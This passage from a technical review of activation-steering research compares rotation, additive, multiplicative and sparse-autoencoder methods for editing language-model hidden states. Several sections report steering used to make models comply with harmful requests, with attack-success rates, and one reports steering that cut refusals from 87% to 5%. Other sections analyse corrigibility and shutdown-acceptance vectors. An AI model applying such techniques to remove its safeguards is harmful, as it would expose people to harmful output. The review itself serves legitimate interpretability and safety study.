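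Vu and Nguyen apply their edit at a different point from Aparin and Gaintseva. At every layer, they rotate the normalised copy of the stream just before each attention and feed-forward block reads it. The stream itself changes only through what the blocks then write to it. Their results therefore don't show what happens when a single edit changes the stream's norm.

Another perplexity measurement used the unsteered model to score the text that the steered model wrote. This perplexity fell below its normal value when steering made the model comply with harmful requests. A low value means that the unsteered model assigns the text a high probability, but steering may still have done damage.

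Aparin and Gaintseva's spherical rule is named after You, Deng and Chen's Spherical Steering (2026), which also rotates only some states. As *Steering Geometry* (2026) describes it, the method treats the difference in means and its opposite as two poles. It rotates a state towards the target pole only if the state is clearly closer to the other one. Aparin and Gaintseva's version moves every token to the same score, so the high perplexity they found may not occur with a method that leaves many tokens unchanged.

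*How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) reports that its norm-preserving rotation was more effective than a matched additive update at making models respond safely to harmful prompts. But the additive update also moved the states in a different pattern, so the difference in norm may not explain the result.

### Choosing the layers to rotate

*Selective Steering* applies rotation only at layers where the mean harmful state and the mean harmless state lie on opposite sides of zero along the refusal direction. The experiments covered eight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and measured attack success, the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer.

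The largest improvements were in models that had been hard to steer. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, attack success was 74%, compared with 39% for Vu and Nguyen's restricted rotation and 13% for their unrestricted one. Perplexity stayed below the paper's threshold for instability at every angle in all eight models, and accuracy on general benchmarks remained close to normal.

Rotation worked best when applied only at layers where unsteered activations for harmful and harmless prompts already lie on opposite sides of the direction's zero point. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, attack success was 85% with these layers, 55% with all layers, and 0% with only the first half, the second half, or a random half. This hints that the model already uses this direction, but those layers could also be easier to steer for other reasons.

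*Selective Steering* also credits its results to preserving the norm, and wrongly argues that Vu and Nguyen's formula doesn't preserve it. The formula replaces the part of a state inside the plane with another vector of the same length in that plane and leaves the part outside the plane alone, so by Pythagoras the norm stays the same. The proof in *Selective Steering* shows only that the formula changes the state at an angle of 0 degrees, not that it changes the state's norm.

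The real difference between the two formulas is what the angle means. Vu and Nguyen rotate a state *to* 200 degrees, wherever it starts, whereas *Selective Steering* rotates it *by* 200 degrees. *Selective Steering* compared the two at the same layers and the same numerical angle, which was chosen to suit its own method. Attack success in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was 85% for rotating by that angle and 0% for rotating to it. Vu and Nguyen's restricted rotation had reached 70% in the same model when applied at all layers and at its own best angle. The comparison is therefore evidence about the choice of angle, not about the norm.

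### Where the rest of the state goes

Fixing both the norm and the angle to s still doesn't determine the steered state. In three dimensions, the states with a given norm and angle to s form a circle, like a line of latitude on a globe with s at the pole. A hidden state has thousands of dimensions, so there are far more such states. Rotating the original state straight towards s gives the one nearest to it.

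Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, choose a different point by asking which change would disturb other features least. For an original state x and a steered state y, they define the expected damage as

(y − x)ᵀΣ(y − x),

where Σ is the average of zzᵀ over hidden states z from ordinary text. Moving a state is costly along directions in which natural states tend to have large components, and cheap along directions that they hardly occupy. If every direction cost the same, the best choice would be the straight rotation. Otherwise, their method searches the line of latitude for a state with lower damage.

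In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, this measure of damage correlated with accuracy at below −0.9 on each of six benchmarks. Steering strength could explain much of this correlation, since stronger steering moves states further and lowers accuracy. The comparison with straight rotation is a better test of whether the choice of point matters, and the gains over straight rotation were small. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, attack success rose from 52.7% to 54.8% and benchmark accuracy from 60.1% to 60.4%. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, attack success fell slightly.

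In a related test, Aparin and Gaintseva kept the norm and the score fixed and turned the remaining part of the state by 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees. On average, this raised perplexity by 22% or 23%, depending on which way they turned it. Turning it towards directions of high natural variation did more harm than turning it towards random ones, though they tried only two directions of each kind. The straight rotation had the lowest perplexity in almost every case. A slightly better state may still exist in a direction they didn't try, as Nguyen and colleagues' small gains suggest.

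A steered state can therefore have a natural norm and score but still be unnatural in other ways, so matching those two numbers is not enough to show that steering has recreated a state the model would produce itself.

### Methods that multiply what is already there

All the rules above can give a state a component along s that it didn't have before. Stoehr and colleagues used a more limited edit, which multiplies whole activation vectors by learned numbers, and compared it with learning a separate vector to add at each place.

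The experiments used two artificial tasks. In one, the prompt contains a false claim, such as that Paris is the capital of Germany, followed by a question asking for the capital. The model must choose between the true answer from its training and the false one from the prompt. In the other, the model completes a sentence such as "When Anne met with Tom, Tom gave the book to", where the right answer is "Anne".

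The training objective rewarded edits that made the model favour the correct answer with one sign and the wrong answer with the opposite sign. It penalised changing the probabilities of other words and editing more places than necessary. The largest models used, GPT2-XL and Pythia-1.4B, have about 1.5 billion parameters.

In GPT-2 small, multiplication and addition gave similar trade-offs between changing the answer and leaving other words alone, and each method produced about half of the best trade-offs. Multiplication used far fewer learned parameters. On a 19-token prompt in GPT2-XL, editing one place per token in each layer takes 912 parameters for multiplication and about 1.46 million for addition.

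Added vectors were better than learned multipliers at changing the answer when Stoehr and colleagues compared them directly on the capital-city task. On their measure, 0 means that the edit always switches the answer as intended, and more negative values are worse. On new prompts of the same form, the added vectors scored −0.12 and the learned multipliers −1.57. With a different prompt template, both did much worse, scoring −2.16 and −2.66. A more flexible version of the multipliers, which computes each one from the activation itself, scored −0.30 on prompts of the same form and −2.10 with the different template.

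Multiplication probably works here because both answers are already available. "Anne" and "Tom" are both in the prompt, and the model already stores the fact that Berlin is the capital of Germany. The edit only has to strengthen one answer relative to the other. In GPT2-XL, the learned multipliers did this by increasing the norm of states at the correct name and decreasing it at the wrong one. So although Aparin and Gaintseva found no sentiment or toxicity information in the norm, changing the norm at selected tokens can still change which answer a model outputs.

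When Stoehr and colleagues trained the added vectors five times on the same prompt, the vectors pointed in different directions each time, while the pattern of changes in norm was more consistent. Many different vectors can therefore produce the same switch, so finding one that works does not show that its direction has a special role in the model.

### Scaling selected dimensions

In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) multiply individual entries of activation vectors inside attention and feed-forward blocks. To choose the entries, they count how often each one is higher for the good response in pairs of good and bad responses. They edit the entries that differ most consistently, up to 100 in total, increasing those that tend to be higher for good responses and decreasing those that tend to be lower.

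The evaluation covered three commonsense reasoning datasets and two mathematics datasets. The method raised average accuracy in Gemma2-9B-it from 78.2% to 84.0%, compared with 81.1% for adding a difference in means to the residual stream. It also had the highest average in LLaMA2-7B-Chat and Qwen3-8B, and it reduced toxic output in all three models.

These comparisons change several things at once, including which activations the method edits and how many. A separate test in Gemma2-9B-it isolates the effect of multiplication. Feng and colleagues kept the same selected entries but added a fixed amount to each instead of multiplying it. This gave 82.1%, which kept about two-thirds of the improvement. Multiplying randomly chosen entries gave 79.1%, so the choice of entries mattered more than the choice between multiplication and addition.

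The multiplication rule can also push a negative entry towards its value for bad responses. Suppose an entry averages −1 for good responses and −3 for bad ones. Because it is consistently higher for good responses, the method multiplies it by a number greater than 1, which could turn a value of −2 into, say, −3. Scaling relative to the midpoint between the two groups would avoid this, but the method scales relative to zero. The method's success therefore doesn't show that every edit moves an activation towards its natural value for good responses.

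Both multiplication methods show that, on some tasks, strengthening and weakening what a model already computes is enough to change its answer. They don't show that additive steering works the same way. An added vector could produce the same answer through a direction that the multipliers don't change, just as Stoehr and colleagues' five training runs produced it with different vectors. A test of whether addition works by rescaling would have to check whether both edits change the same quantities inside the model, and whether blocking those changes removes the added vector's effect.

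### Which sense of "new" these experiments test

The comparisons of angle and norm concern the geometric sense of "new", so they can't tell a used direction from a dormant one.

Some of the experiments also bear indirectly on the statistical sense. Aparin and Gaintseva's probes show that natural states vary with sentiment along some direction, though not necessarily s. Both *Selective Steering* and Feng and colleagues choose layers or entries where natural activations already differ between two sets of examples. Their edits are therefore more likely to act on something the model represents, but neither method checks how far the edited values lie outside the natural range.

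Multiplication can't activate a unit whose value is always exactly zero, such as the dormant unit in Makelov and colleagues' small network. But a dormant direction can have a constant non-zero value, and multiplying that value has the same effect as adding a constant to it. Multiplying an activation the model normally uses could also make it unusually large, which could affect units in later layers that are inactive in natural runs.

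None of these experiments tests the causal sense, because they all measure responses to edited states rather than to natural differences between texts.

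## Whether natural activations already vary along the steering vector

One can check whether a steering vector s is new in the statistical sense by looking at where natural activations fall along it, without steering the model.

### Variance, separation and capture

The simplest measurement is the variance of x·s over many natural states. It measures how far the states spread along s, but not whether that spread is related to the concept. Suppose film reviews have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction, mostly because they vary in length, and the averages for kind and harsh reviews differ by only 1. Along a second direction, the standard deviation within each group is 0.1 and the averages differ by 0.4. The second direction has far less variance but carries much more information about sentiment.

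The discriminability index, d′, measures separation as the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the typical standard deviation within a group. It is 0.1 for the first direction and 4 for the second. Another measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen kind review lies further along s than a randomly chosen harsh one. If the distributions are bell-shaped, it would be about 0.53 for the first direction, barely above chance, and 0.998 for the second.

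The capture fraction starts from a subspace instead. One fits k directions to natural states, usually the k along which the states are most spread out, and asks how much of the steering vector's squared length lies within them:

capture = ‖VVᵀs‖² / ‖s‖²

Here the columns of V are the k directions, which are orthogonal and scaled to length 1. A random vector's squared length is spread evenly over all d dimensions on average, so its expected capture is k/d. For example, ten directions in a 4,096-dimensional space would capture about 0.24% of its squared length on average. Because the formula uses squared lengths, a capture of 95% means that s lies 13 degrees from the subspace, 10% means 72 degrees, and 3% means 80 degrees.

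Measuring separation on the same examples that produced the vector can greatly inflate the result. Suppose two groups of 250 examples come from the same distribution, with equal spread in all 4,096 dimensions. Their averages will still differ by chance, and d′ along the line between those averages will be about 5.7. On new examples, it will be about 0. Real activations spread much less evenly across dimensions, which makes the inflation smaller.

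### Separation and successful steering

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) tested steering vectors on 36 datasets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. For each dataset, Braun computed the difference in mean activations between the two answers from 250 pairs in Llama 2-7B-Chat, then tested this vector on 500 other prompts. The vectors steered more reliably on datasets where the activations for the two answers were better separated along the vector.

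Steering also tended to work better when the examples in a dataset agreed on a direction. In the most steerable datasets, the activation difference between the two answers to each question pointed in roughly the same direction as the average difference. In the least steerable datasets, these differences were scattered, and some were perpendicular to the average.

If these vectors worked only through dormant directions, we would have no obvious reason to expect natural separation to predict their effect. The correlation is therefore evidence for used directions, at least for the behaviours that steer well. But when single differences disagree, their average is a noisier estimate, and a noisy vector might steer badly for that reason alone. Braun also measured separation on the same examples used to produce the vectors, so the ranking of the datasets is more informative than the values of d′.

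Good separation also does not identify a unique direction. Braun built vectors for the same behaviours from seven kinds of prompt, which varied in whether they included instructions, worked examples and filled-in answers. The vectors pointed in clearly different directions but performed about equally well.

### One pole or two

*Conceptors for Semantic Steering* recorded hidden states for 100 pairs of sentences with opposite sentiment and found the ten main directions of the combined set. In Gemma-2-2B-IT and Gemma-2-9B-IT, these directions captured at least 95% of the difference in means between positive and negative sentences, compared with chance levels of about 0.4% and 0.3%, respectively. Ten directions fitted to the positive sentences alone, or to the negative ones alone, captured about 10%.

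The same pattern appeared for depressive versus healthy language in the Gemma models. The contrast was smaller for political leaning, and the subspaces captured less in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, but the two-pole subspace still captured more than either pole alone.

Some of the 95% follows from how the vector is constructed, so the figure does not prove that steering moves states along a direction the model already uses. A difference in means is a weighted sum of the same states used to fit the subspace, with positive weights for one pole and negative weights for the other. A subspace with enough directions to describe all 200 states exactly would capture 100% of the vector for any concept, and even for a random division of the sentences into two groups. The capture figure therefore tests only whether the first ten directions are enough.

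Pooling the poles also makes the vector more likely to appear among those first ten directions. With equal numbers of positive and negative sentences, the variance along s is the variance within the poles plus a quarter of the squared gap between their means. Suppose the variance along s is 1 within each pole and the gap is 12. Pooling then raises it to 37. If the tenth-largest variance is 20, s will be missing from the main directions of either pole but prominent in those of the combined set.

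The low single-pole figure implies that the high figure must come mainly from the gap between the poles. In many models a few directions hold much of the variance of any set of sentences, so even a meaningless difference could have a high capture. But then the subspace for one pole should have captured the vector nearly as well. The high figure is therefore evidence of strong separation in these sentences, much like a large d′.

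Only 10% of the variation among positive sentences was along s, though this is more than 20 times the chance level. The direction may mainly distinguish positive from negative sentences and only weakly track how enthusiastic they are. Or the positive sentences may all have been about equally enthusiastic, as sentences written to contrast with negative ones might well be. Measuring x·s on reviews ranging from lukewarm to ecstatic would help decide between these explanations. If x·s hardly changed, pushing a positive review further along s would not reproduce a natural increase in enthusiasm.

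None of this shows how the captured vector steers. The main comparison of steering methods in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* used a different additive vector, the average of both poles minus the average of random sentences.

### Effective vectors in quiet directions

Vectors trained for their effect can look very different. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, studied models whose reasoning had improved through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. They froze the original model and trained one vector for each chosen layer so that adding it to every hidden state there made the original imitate the improved model. On most tasks these vectors recovered more than 85% of the improvement.

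The trained vectors lay mostly outside the directions in which natural activations vary most. The top 10% of directions by variance would capture 10% of a random vector. Cai and colleagues found that, on four science topics, these directions captured only 1% to 2% of the trained vectors. When the researchers confined the vectors to the top 30% of directions during training, the vectors did not recover the improvement.

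A low capture like this doesn't show that the vectors are dormant. The sentiment direction in the example above, with a standard deviation of 0.1, would also fall outside any subspace chosen for its high variance, yet it separates the reviews almost perfectly. Training may have kept the vectors out of the high-variance directions because pushing along those directions disturbs too much else, which is the assumption behind Nguyen and colleagues' measure of damage. One could test whether the trained vectors are used by checking whether natural states differ along them, for example between correct and incorrect solutions.

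Another result makes it harder to treat any one of these vectors as the model's own reasoning direction. Cai and colleagues trained eight sets of vectors for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, one after another, each orthogonal to all the earlier ones. The model reached 67.5% accuracy on a science benchmark with the first set and still reached 62.0% with the eighth.

### Emotion axes and new words

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, built vectors from one set of texts and tested them on quite different ones. The vectors were for two dimensions from the psychology of emotion: valence, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, which runs from calm to excited. For each of 27 emotions, they first computed a vector, the difference in mean activation between texts expressing that emotion and neutral texts. They then asked the model to rate the emotions'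 names for valence and arousal, and looked for two directions that would order the 27 vectors by those ratings.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, positions along these axes correlated with the ratings at 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal, but these correlations come from only 27 points, all of which were used in the fit. A better test used 44,728 English words that people had rated for valence and arousal. At the best layers, the model's hidden states for these words correlated with the human ratings at 0.71 along the valence axis and 0.23 along the arousal axis. The valence axis accounts for about half the variation in human ratings, and the arousal axis for about 5%.

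For valence, this is good evidence that natural activations vary along the axis. Steering along it also made the model's text more pleasant or unpleasant. Arousal is harder to interpret, because steering along its axis had strong effects despite the weak correlation. Steering towards high arousal cut refusals of harmful requests from 87% to 5% in one benchmark, and steering towards low arousal raised refusals of harmless requests from 20% to 86% in another. Steering along random directions had little effect.

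Sun and colleagues suggest that single words carry little information about arousal because arousal depends on context. Passages rated for arousal would be a fairer test. Sun and colleagues also found that words typical of refusals, such as "sorry", lie in a different part of the two-dimensional space from words typical of compliance, such as "sure". Steering could therefore change refusals by making those words more or less likely, whether or not arousal normally affects the model's refusals.

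### Natural changes that miss the vector

Another test changes the model's behaviour without steering and checks whether the hidden states move along the steering vector. Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, using replies to people seeking emotional support. They computed three vectors, for expressing warmth, showing understanding and asking about the person's experience. Each vector was the difference between the mean hidden states for 100 replies that showed the behaviour and 100 that did not. Steering with each vector raised the corresponding score in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

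They then gave the models personas, with prompts such as "You are a cynical person", and measured how the average hidden state differed from its value under the plain prompt "You are a person". Only 2.6% to 3.1% of the squared length of this difference lay in the space spanned by the three empathy vectors. Three random vectors would account for less than 0.1%, so the overlap is small but roughly 30 to 40 times the chance level.

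One would expect most of it to be elsewhere, because a persona changes vocabulary, style and opinions as well as empathy. The warmth scores are stronger evidence. The cynical persona lowered warmth by up to 0.74 points on a scale from 0 to 2, yet no persona changed the angular concept score for the warmth vector by more than 0.055. In Llama and Mistral, steering with the vector changed the two measures together. Personas could therefore change warmth substantially with little movement along the steering direction.

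Differences in method could account for some of this. Ha and colleagues computed the steering vectors from the last token of human-written replies, but measured the persona shifts by averaging over all tokens of model-written replies. The vectors also depended on which replies were compared. In Llama, the cosine between the vectors for understanding and asking went from −0.41 to −0.14 when the replies compared for each vector were matched on the other two qualities. A vector computed from the persona replies might fit the persona shifts better, but it would need testing on new personas.

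### Does the direction change from region to region?

A difference in means also averages over inputs that might need different vectors. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that natural activations lie on curved surfaces (activation manifolds), so the best steering direction depends on where the activation is. Its method maps activations into new coordinates, moves them in a straight line there and maps them back, so their path through the original space can bend.

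To test for curvature, they trained networks to compress activations into a few coordinates and reconstruct them. They then divided the length of the shortest path between two activations by the straight-line distance between them, and took ratios that differed from 1 as evidence against a flat space. But they measured the path in the units of the reconstructed activations and the straight line in the compressed coordinates, so the ratio reflects changes of scale as well as curvature. For example, a perfectly flat reconstruction that multiplied every coordinate by 5 would give a ratio of 5.

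Their comparison of local directions is easier to interpret. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, they used questions about whether an assistant would accept correction or shutdown. They clustered the activations for the unwanted answers and computed a separate steering vector from each cluster to the matching wanted answers. These local vectors pointed well away from the global steering vector.

Some of that departure would appear even if the same direction suited every question. Suppose the wanted answer always lies 4 units along s from the unwanted one, apart from random differences. A cluster of unwanted answers might by chance lie 3 units to one side, while their partners show no such bias. The vector from the cluster to the partners then runs 4 units along s and 3 units back across, at 37 degrees to s. The answer letters could have a similar effect. A and B were assigned in random order, so if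 a cluster contains only unwanted answers marked A, their partners are all marked B, and the local vector includes the difference between the letters. Grouping the questions by topic, before looking at any activations, would avoid both problems.

Curved steering beat linear steering in seven of eight comparisons on multiple-choice behaviours. On open-ended traits such as humour and rudeness, it won three comparisons, lost four and tied one. The one multiple-choice comparison it lost used the same model and dataset that Raval and colleagues chose to illustrate local directions. Following a curved path did not help in that case, even though the local vectors differed from the global one.

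### The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis

In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose that each input has its own geometry. They compare the hidden state for a prompt with the state for the same prompt plus an instruction to express the concept. The line from the first state to the second is the central axis for that input. They hypothesize that the change between the two states is a sum of many concept vectors, which overlap because a model has more concepts than dimensions.

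A steering vector shared by all inputs will usually point partly along an input's axis and partly away from it. Gao and colleagues describe the sideways part using the normal plane, which is at right angles to the axis. One direction in this plane comes from the target concept and the other from the main sideways variation of the remaining concepts. In some sectors of the plane, called sensitive sectors, a sideways push helps the target concept appear. In others, it favours competing concepts and delays or suppresses the target. Gao's (2026) talk slides, *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering*, show this as a cylinder around each input, with a disk around the axis in which only certain wedges are "hot".

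The hypothesis implies that one can measure how far a vector points sideways, away from the axis, but cannot tell from the axis which sectors are sensitive, because different mixtures of concepts can add up to the same change. For example, suppose three concepts in two dimensions point right, up and diagonally between them. A diagonal change could be equal parts right and up, or the diagonal concept alone. A sideways push would disturb different concepts in these two cases, even though the axis is the same.

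The claim that sensitive sectors exist is the part of the hypothesis that could be wrong, since an axis and a plane can be drawn around any vector. Gao and colleagues looked for these sectors by steering single inputs in many directions around the axis and measuring how likely the model was to produce a sentence expressing the concept. In their examples, some sectors consistently raised this probability and others lowered it, and the sectors stayed in roughly the same place as steering along the axis grew stronger.

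In tests on 100 concepts in Gemma-2B-IT and Llama 2-7B-Chat, shrinking the sideways part of the steering vector raised both the strength at which the concept appeared and the strength at which the text broke down. This fits the hypothesis, but shrinking part of a vector also shortens the whole vector, which should raise both strengths anyway.

Another test compared pairs of prompts steered towards the same concept. If the axis determined the sensitive sectors, prompts with similar axes should respond at similar steering strengths. The correlation was −0.034, indistinguishable from zero. This could be because the axis does not determine the sectors, or because the measure of when the concept first appears is noisy. The result is stronger as a warning that two inputs can undergo nearly the same natural change and still respond differently to the same vector.

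### One vector, two kinds of input

Even without curvature or sensitive sectors, a steering vector can lie close to the direction the model uses for some inputs and far from the direction it uses for others. Suppose kind and harsh reviews of comedies differ by 6 units along one direction, kind and harsh reviews of documentaries differ by 6 units along a perpendicular direction, and later layers use each direction for the reviews that vary along it. If 90% of the reviews in the sample are about comedies, the difference in means between kind and harsh reviews will lie about 6 degrees from the comedy direction and 84 degrees from the documentary direction.

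Adding 5 units of this vector to a comedy review's activation moves it almost entirely along the direction in which comedy reviews naturally vary. Adding the same 5 units to a documentary review's activation moves it only about 0.55 units along the sentiment direction for documentaries, and nearly 5 units along a direction in which documentary reviews barely vary. If later layers respond to that larger movement anyway, the verdict changes because of a shift in activations that documentary reviews never produce on their own.

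Along the steering vector, kind and harsh comedy reviews are almost 6 units apart, but kind and harsh documentary reviews are less than 1 unit apart. Measurements on the whole sample could easily hide this difference, because the two sentiment directions together capture all of the vector and the many comedy reviews keep the overall separation high. One has to measure separation within each genre to see it.

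## Breaking steering vectors into known features with sparse autoencoders

A steering vector can mix several directions, as the one for comedies and documentaries did, and measurements of the whole vector don't separate them. They might be separated by a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a large set of directions, called features, and describes each hidden state as a sum of a few of them. If a steering vector were also a sum of a few known features, steering with it would reweight directions along which natural activations already vary.

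### How a sparse autoencoder describes a state

The encoder turns a hidden state x into a list of feature activations f, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximation x̂ of the state:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

For each feature, the encoder takes the dot product of x with the feature's encoder direction and adds a fixed number, the feature's bias. The function σ sets the result to zero unless it is positive and large enough, and its output is the feature's activation. The decoder then multiplies each feature's direction by its activation, sums the results and adds a fixed vector to produce x̂. Training makes x̂ close to x while keeping most activations at zero.

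*Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides sparse autoencoders of typical size for Qwen models. For Qwen3-8B, whose hidden states have 4,096 entries, each autoencoder has about 64,000 features, of which 50 or 100 can be active at once. In one example, a Qwen3 model mixed Chinese into its answer to an English prompt. The Qwen team found a strongly active feature for Chinese text, and suppressing it removed the Chinese.

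Suppose a steering vector were 3 units of one such feature plus 2 units of another. Both features come from natural activations, so the vector would not be new in the statistical sense, though it could still be new in the causal sense. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) separates features that are more sensitive to the input from features that affect the output.

The sum also has to be short. An autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B might have 16,384 features in a space of 2,304 dimensions, so a long enough sum with positive and negative coefficients can usually reproduce any vector, including a random one.

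### Why the direct method fails

In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) put steering vectors directly into a sparse autoencoder's encoder. Their main example was a vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, at layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B. They computed it from pairs of answers to questions about changing an AI model's behavior, such as whether the model consents to being less helpful to free-plan users.

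They also encoded a vector of zeros, which contains no features, and got nearly the same result as for the corrigibility vector. The most active feature, number 4888, had an activation of 95.04 for the corrigibility vector and 89.06 for the zero vector. The second most active feature had activations of 36.34 and 35.94. Vectors for six other behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, had the same top two features.

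These activations come almost entirely from the encoder's biases, because a steering vector is much shorter than an ordinary hidden state and so has small dot products with the encoder directions.

Lengthening the vector doesn't fix this. Ordinary hidden states have a large negative component along feature 4888, whatever the text, and the feature's bias cancels it. Both sets of answers share that component, so subtracting one mean from the other removes it. The corrigibility vector contributes only about 6 to the feature's activation, and the bias contributes the other 89. Making the vector ten times longer would raise its contribution to 60 and the total to 149, but canceling the bias would require a contribution near −89.

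### Negative parts and false positives

A difference in means also has negative parts, because some features are more active on the negative prompts. Of the features that were active on either set of corrigibility prompts, 51.2% were more active on the negative ones. An ordinary sparse autoencoder can't give these features a negative activation, so it sets them to zero. For each of the seven behaviours, between 44 and 58 of the 100 features that differed most were more active on the negative prompts.

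A share near half is weak evidence that the negative parts matter, since chance differences between two sets of prompts would also split about evenly. Individual features give stronger evidence. Feature 14004 was strongly active on the negative corrigibility prompts but not on the positive ones, so the steering vector should reduce it. The encoder instead gave feature 14004 an activation of zero and gave a positive activation to feature 3517, which was rarely active on either set of prompts.

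This happens because the two features point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.82. Suppose a vector consists only of −10 units of feature 14004. Its dot product with the direction of feature 3517 is −10 × −0.82 = 8.2. If we ignore biases and assume that the encoder and decoder use the same directions, the autoencoder represents the vector as 8.2 units of feature 3517.

This description identifies the wrong feature and leaves out part of the vector. Subtracting 8.2 units of feature 3517 from the original vector leaves a remainder of length 5.7, whose squared length is about a third of the original's. Someone could mistake this remainder for a new direction, even though a single known feature with a negative coefficient accounts for the whole vector.

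Mayne and colleagues suggest that the right description of a steering vector may depend on the state it is added to. The vector reduces feature 14004 when that feature is active, but if the feature is already at zero, the vector may activate feature 3517 instead. These two changes could affect behaviour differently, in which case no single list of features would describe the vector in every state.

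### Two poles without a single signed feature

A sentiment steering vector could reflect a single quantity that is positive for praise and negative for complaint, or it could combine two separate features. Suppose kind film reviews have 6 units of a praise feature, harsh reviews have 4 units of a complaint feature, and the two features are at right angles. The difference in means is then 6 units of praise minus 4 units of complaint, so the complaint feature has a negative coefficient.

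Adding the whole vector once shows that it differs from a single signed feature, although it looks like one when reviews are measured along it, with kind reviews at 5.0 and harsh ones at −2.2.

| Review | Praise before | Praise after | Complaint before | Complaint after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Kind | 6 | 12 | 0 | −4 |

The harsh review ends up with exactly the features of a kind one. The kind review ends up with twice the usual praise and a negative amount of complaint, which no natural review in the example has. So adding a vector made entirely of known features can produce a natural or an unnatural state, depending on the starting point. A subspace fitted to both poles of sentiment would capture the vector well whether sentiment was one signed feature or two separate features.

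### Encoding before subtracting

Mayne and colleagues propose avoiding both problems by encoding the positive and negative prompts separately and then subtracting the feature activations. The encoder then receives only ordinary hidden states, and the differences can be negative. But each pair of prompts needs two decompositions, so errors from both enter the result.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a similar order of steps in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*. They encoded both sets of examples, chose the features that best separated them, and multiplied those features' activations by a factor m between 10 and 100. They then decoded the states, restored whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct, and took the difference in means. Because everything else stays the same, the new vector is

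s + (m − 1) Σ Δᵢdᵢ,

where s is the original difference in means (not scaled to length 1), dᵢ is the direction of a chosen feature, and Δᵢ is the difference in its average activation between the two sets.

With a large m, the chosen features can dominate the vector. In Llama-3.1-8B, such vectors raised the success rate of difference-in-means steering by 2 to 16 percentage points on six concepts. With 50 test prompts per concept, a 2-point gain corresponds to one prompt, and the researchers tried many combinations of settings. Still, the results suggest that features found in natural activations can produce much of a vector's effect.

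In vision models, *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) uses an edit that can only rescale features already active for an image. The edit multiplies those features' activations, decodes the result, and subtracts the ordinary reconstruction, which cancels the decoder's fixed vector.

### Searching for a signed sum

Another remedy is to drop the encoder and search directly for a few feature directions that add up to the steering vector. This avoids the biases, but Mayne and colleagues point out that the search must also handle negative coefficients. When two features are nearly opposite, reducing one can fit the vector about as well as increasing the other, so the search may not identify which of them matters.

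A signed sum can also steer well without explaining much. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) uses signed sums of a few features to intervene on a network that chooses actions. It treats success as evidence that a few directions can make a useful intervention, but not as evidence that any naturally active feature represents one meaningful concept.

### Measuring which features change in the output

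In *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) studied a steering vector's effects instead of its parts. They generated short texts from Gemma 2 2B with and without steering, ran the texts back through the model, and compared the average feature activations.

One feature was active on months that followed a day, as in "1st of January". Steering with its direction mostly increased other features, including those for the digits of years, which makes sense because a year often follows such a date. Steering with a feature's direction can therefore produce something quite different from the text that normally activates the feature, and a steering vector's effect on the output can't be predicted from a list of its features alone.

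They then fitted a linear map from 50,000 vectors to their effects on features, and used it to construct vectors designed to increase a chosen feature while changing others as little as possible. They tested the methods on nine topics, using a score from 0 to 1 that combined success and coherence. At each method's best strength, the targeted vectors averaged 0.36, differences in means 0.22, and the features' own directions 0.13. For London, the scores were 0.54, 0.05 and 0.01, in the same order.

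The low scores for the features' own directions may partly reflect a poor choice of features. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) show in *Steering LLMs?* that feature steering works much better when the features are chosen using labelled text and a measure of their effect on the output. On one steering benchmark, this method nearly matched a light form of fine-tuning, though prompting still did better.

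Feature-targeted steering doesn't show whether a vector acts along a direction the model already uses or a dormant one. If a vector makes the model write about London, the finished text will activate London features when the model reads it, regardless of how the vector produced that text.

### Autoencoders with signed features

Some frequently active features behave like the positive and negative sides of one quantity. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found that most features active on more than 30% of tokens had a partner pointing in nearly the opposite direction. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives this pairing from the training objective in a simple case. The best autoencoder with non-negative activations uses two opposite features to reconstruct one number that is often non-zero. The pairs disappear when an autoencoder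 allows negative activations.

The two sides of a line can mean different things in different texts. In Gemma 2 2B, one pair seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Steering along several such pairs moved the model's continuation towards the idea that the chosen side had marked in that text. A language model judged 2–5% of the continuations unclear when it compared them with examples from the same text, and 53–80% when the examples came from other texts. These lines may track which idea is current, so a steering vector along one of them could have a different meaning in each context.

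*AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) builds signed features into the autoencoder by keeping the activations with the largest absolute values, whether positive or negative. In sentences that differed by one word, one feature was positive for "man" and negative for "woman". On a safety benchmark, steering with signed features in two models gave scores within about 1 percentage point of difference-in-means steering. That makes signed features practical for steering, but one example doesn't show how often a feature's two signs have opposite meanings.

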